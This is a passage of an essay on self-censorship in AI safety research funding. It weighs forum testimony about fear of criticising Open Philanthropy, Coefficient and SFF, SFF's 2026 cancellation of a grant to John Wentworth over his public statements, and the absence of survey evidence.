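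A researcher who wrongly expects a funder to punish criticism is unlikely to discover her mistake. If she stays silent, neither she nor her colleagues see how the funder would have reacted. If she speaks and her next application fails, she learns little, because most applications fail anyway. In one 2026 round described by Manifund, a new fund supported 33 of 581 projects. An average applicant who had criticized the fund would have had a 94% chance of rejection if the fund ignored criticism, and a 100% chance if it rejected every critic. If she had thought these two policies equally likely, a rejection should raise her estimate that the fund penalizes critics only to about 51%. She might raise it much further if she is already worried.

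Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, similarly wrote in late 2024 that the funder turned down the vast majority of opportunities for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular cases were wrong. Often, he said, the work was good but suited another funder better, or Open Philanthropy had other priorities that quarter. He is right that a rejection is poor evidence of punishment, but for the same reason, applicants would find it hard to notice a real penalty. A long-standing grantee who lost her money just after criticising the funder would have better grounds for suspicion.

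Funders could make such fears less persistent by explaining rejections, although this takes time and can start arguments. More independent funders would also help, by reducing what a critic has to lose. Lewars concedes that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer and is more likely to find one when many funders decide separately. He thinks a handful of large funders who consult each other would be safer than either one or a hundred.

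### What people in the field have said

The field became more dependent on Open Philanthropy in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable foundation collapsed. In early 2023 a programmer who had recently moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, wrote that people there kept telling him they were holding back disagreements. Most were afraid of annoying an important funder by criticising its ideas or questioning its honesty. He thought they exaggerated the danger but should speak up even if it was real. He acknowledged that this was easier for him because he could go back to the software industry.

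This is second-hand evidence of self-censorship, and several people may have told him about the same cases. One first-hand reply came from a woman who had published a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. She had once thought that people who feared for their careers were being irrational. Then an organisation committed to longtermism rejected her job application because she did not accept the idea. She did not resent this, and an organisation may reasonably want staff who share its aims. But she concluded that dissent could harm a career more than she had believed.

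In another post from the same period, the writer had worked in grantmaking and knew many of the funders personally, but still felt very nervous around them. Because there were only a few funders and they seemed to have similar opinions, upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from senior jobs. The writer described fear rather than an act of self-censorship, but also thought that the people best placed to criticise the movement generally stayed quiet. A philosopher who runs a blog critical of effective altruism reported the opposite experience. Effective altruists regularly invited him to speak, and he found them more open to criticism than other academic communities he knew.

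In 2024 a forum user argued that criticising AI companies carried similar risks. Many people who enter AI safety hope to work for these companies, so a reputation as a critic could close off the best-paid jobs in the field. The user added that Open Philanthropy mostly funded strategies that suited the companies, and that insiders dismissed more outspoken groups as untrustworthy. The creator of a website that rates the companies' safety practices disagreed about the funder. Senior researchers had overwhelmingly praised the site, and he was fairly sure Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the companies. But he agreed that people often kept quiet in public because they worried about the effects on themselves or their organisations.

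The sharpest public attack on Open Philanthropy came later that year from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. He wrote that it would no longer support people who might embarrass it. According to him, it never stated this rule but gradually reduced funding for anyone who didn't infer it. He also guessed that criticising Moskovitz in public could make a grant less likely. Habryka warned readers that he was speculating. He had inside knowledge but also a grievance, because his organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. The person who had started the discussion later said they had almost stayed silent for fear of social repercussions, and had then avoided the forum for three days because they expected people to be angry.

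Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. He said several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare. When readers doubted him, he posted examples that a colleague had collected, but two turned out to involve journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The examples were statements about AI companies, so they do not show how freely grantees criticised Open Philanthropy itself.

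Later events suggest that some of the fears were exaggerated. In 2024 Habryka guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not get Open Philanthropy's support if it applied. By September 2026 Coefficient had announced a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years. Habryka set up Lightcone Commons in July 2026, and Moskovitz became one of its first funders despite Habryka's public criticism of him. These cases are evidence against a permanent blacklist, but they do not show that a junior researcher would be equally safe, because a prominent critic with his own platform is harder to ignore. The funders' attitudes may also have changed after 2024.

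### A penalty for public statements

On 3 October 2026, SFF openly cancelled its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, citing his public statements, which it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid. Manifund's account does not describe the statements, so it gives no reason to think SFF was punishing criticism of itself or of an AI company. A funder may reasonably refuse to support someone whose conduct it finds unacceptable.

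The decision could still have a chilling effect, because other applicants now know that they can lose a grant over public statements. SFF's operator has separately said that it does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Applying such a rule takes a lot of judgement, so a researcher who wants to call a company reckless might soften a sound criticism because she is unsure what is allowed, even if the rule was meant only for abuse. There is no evidence yet of how many applicants have done this.

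### Visible criticism and invisible silence

There seems to be no published survey on whether AI safety researchers hold back criticism of funders or companies. The nearest attempt was a set of hasty Twitter polls in 2023 by the former grantmaker who felt nervous around funders. The polls reached mainly the poster's own followers, and the poster called the polls "obviously very biased". The survey of health researchers found no pressure from philanthropic funders, but it covered too few philanthropically funded trials to make up for the missing evidence.

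A proper survey would be feasible because Coefficient publishes most of its grants, including 189 from its AI fund in 2025. A research team could invite every listed recipient and report a response rate, as Kempner did with sex researchers. It would also need to reach rejected applicants and people who had left the field, whom no public list covers. The field is so small that a job title and a research topic might identify a respondent. The team would also need money from someone other than the funders it was asking about, or it might be tempted to soften its own report.

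People often criticize funders on the forums, and much of this criticism is signed. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a former recommender for the fund says it runs its grant process badly and complains that the job took far more than the promised 30 hours. Lewars published his case against Coefficient's dominance under his own name, even though his work depends on good relations with donors. Such posts would not exist if everyone in the field were too frightened to speak, and the Canadian and Australian government scientists had nothing comparable.

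But forums, like the collection of whistleblower cases, include only people who spoke up. They often have unusual protection, such as a separate career, an established reputation or no prospect of a grant. The former grantmaker noticed that many complaints about the movement's leaders came from newcomers or anonymous accounts. The forums therefore show that people are not generally silent, but not how common silence is among those who depend on one grant.

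Pressure may also lead some people to hide their doubts about AI risk and others to understate their fears. One forum user described massive social pressure within effective altruism to take the danger from AI seriously, and suspected that some people who privately thought it was nonsense gave diplomatic answers. Another replied that believers tone down their fears when talking to outsiders. A third, who disagreed with many common views about AI risk, felt that people had ignored his arguments but had not censored him. All three were describing the social atmosphere more than the risk of losing a grant.

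### Topics nobody proposes

Most of this testimony is about criticism people withheld. Much less of it is about research topics they avoided, and hardly any of that is first-hand. Habryka reported that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted to several organisations that they could lose all their funding if they started working in certain areas. He named possible AI sentience as a topic it could not fund. An organisation that dropped a project after such a hint would be responding to a threat, so its self-censorship would not be anticipatory. If Open Philanthropy merely declined to pay for the work, a researcher who proposed something else would only be following its rules.

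The funder's limits were clearest in politics. Muehlhauser confirmed that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy, but said that the boundary was fuzzy and that he regularly recommended such projects to other donors. Habryka thought policy groups would avoid Republicans entirely to be safe. Muehlhauser replied that the foundation already supported grantees who worked with Republicans, and that the shortage was of good projects, not money. Both could be right, because groups that expected a refusal might never have proposed the projects Muehlhauser was looking for.

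A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people there hesitated to start projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is the clearest statement about avoided topics in AI safety, but it concerns a company. In the testimony described here, no safety researcher has said anything as direct about a philanthropic funder.

Money can also change what researchers study by attracting them to a subject. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have joked about the appeal of a field that offers students, funding and free pizza. A young researcher may choose it because she finds it interesting and can get a grant, not because she fears anyone, but the topics she passes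 over are as neglected as if she had been afraid to propose them.
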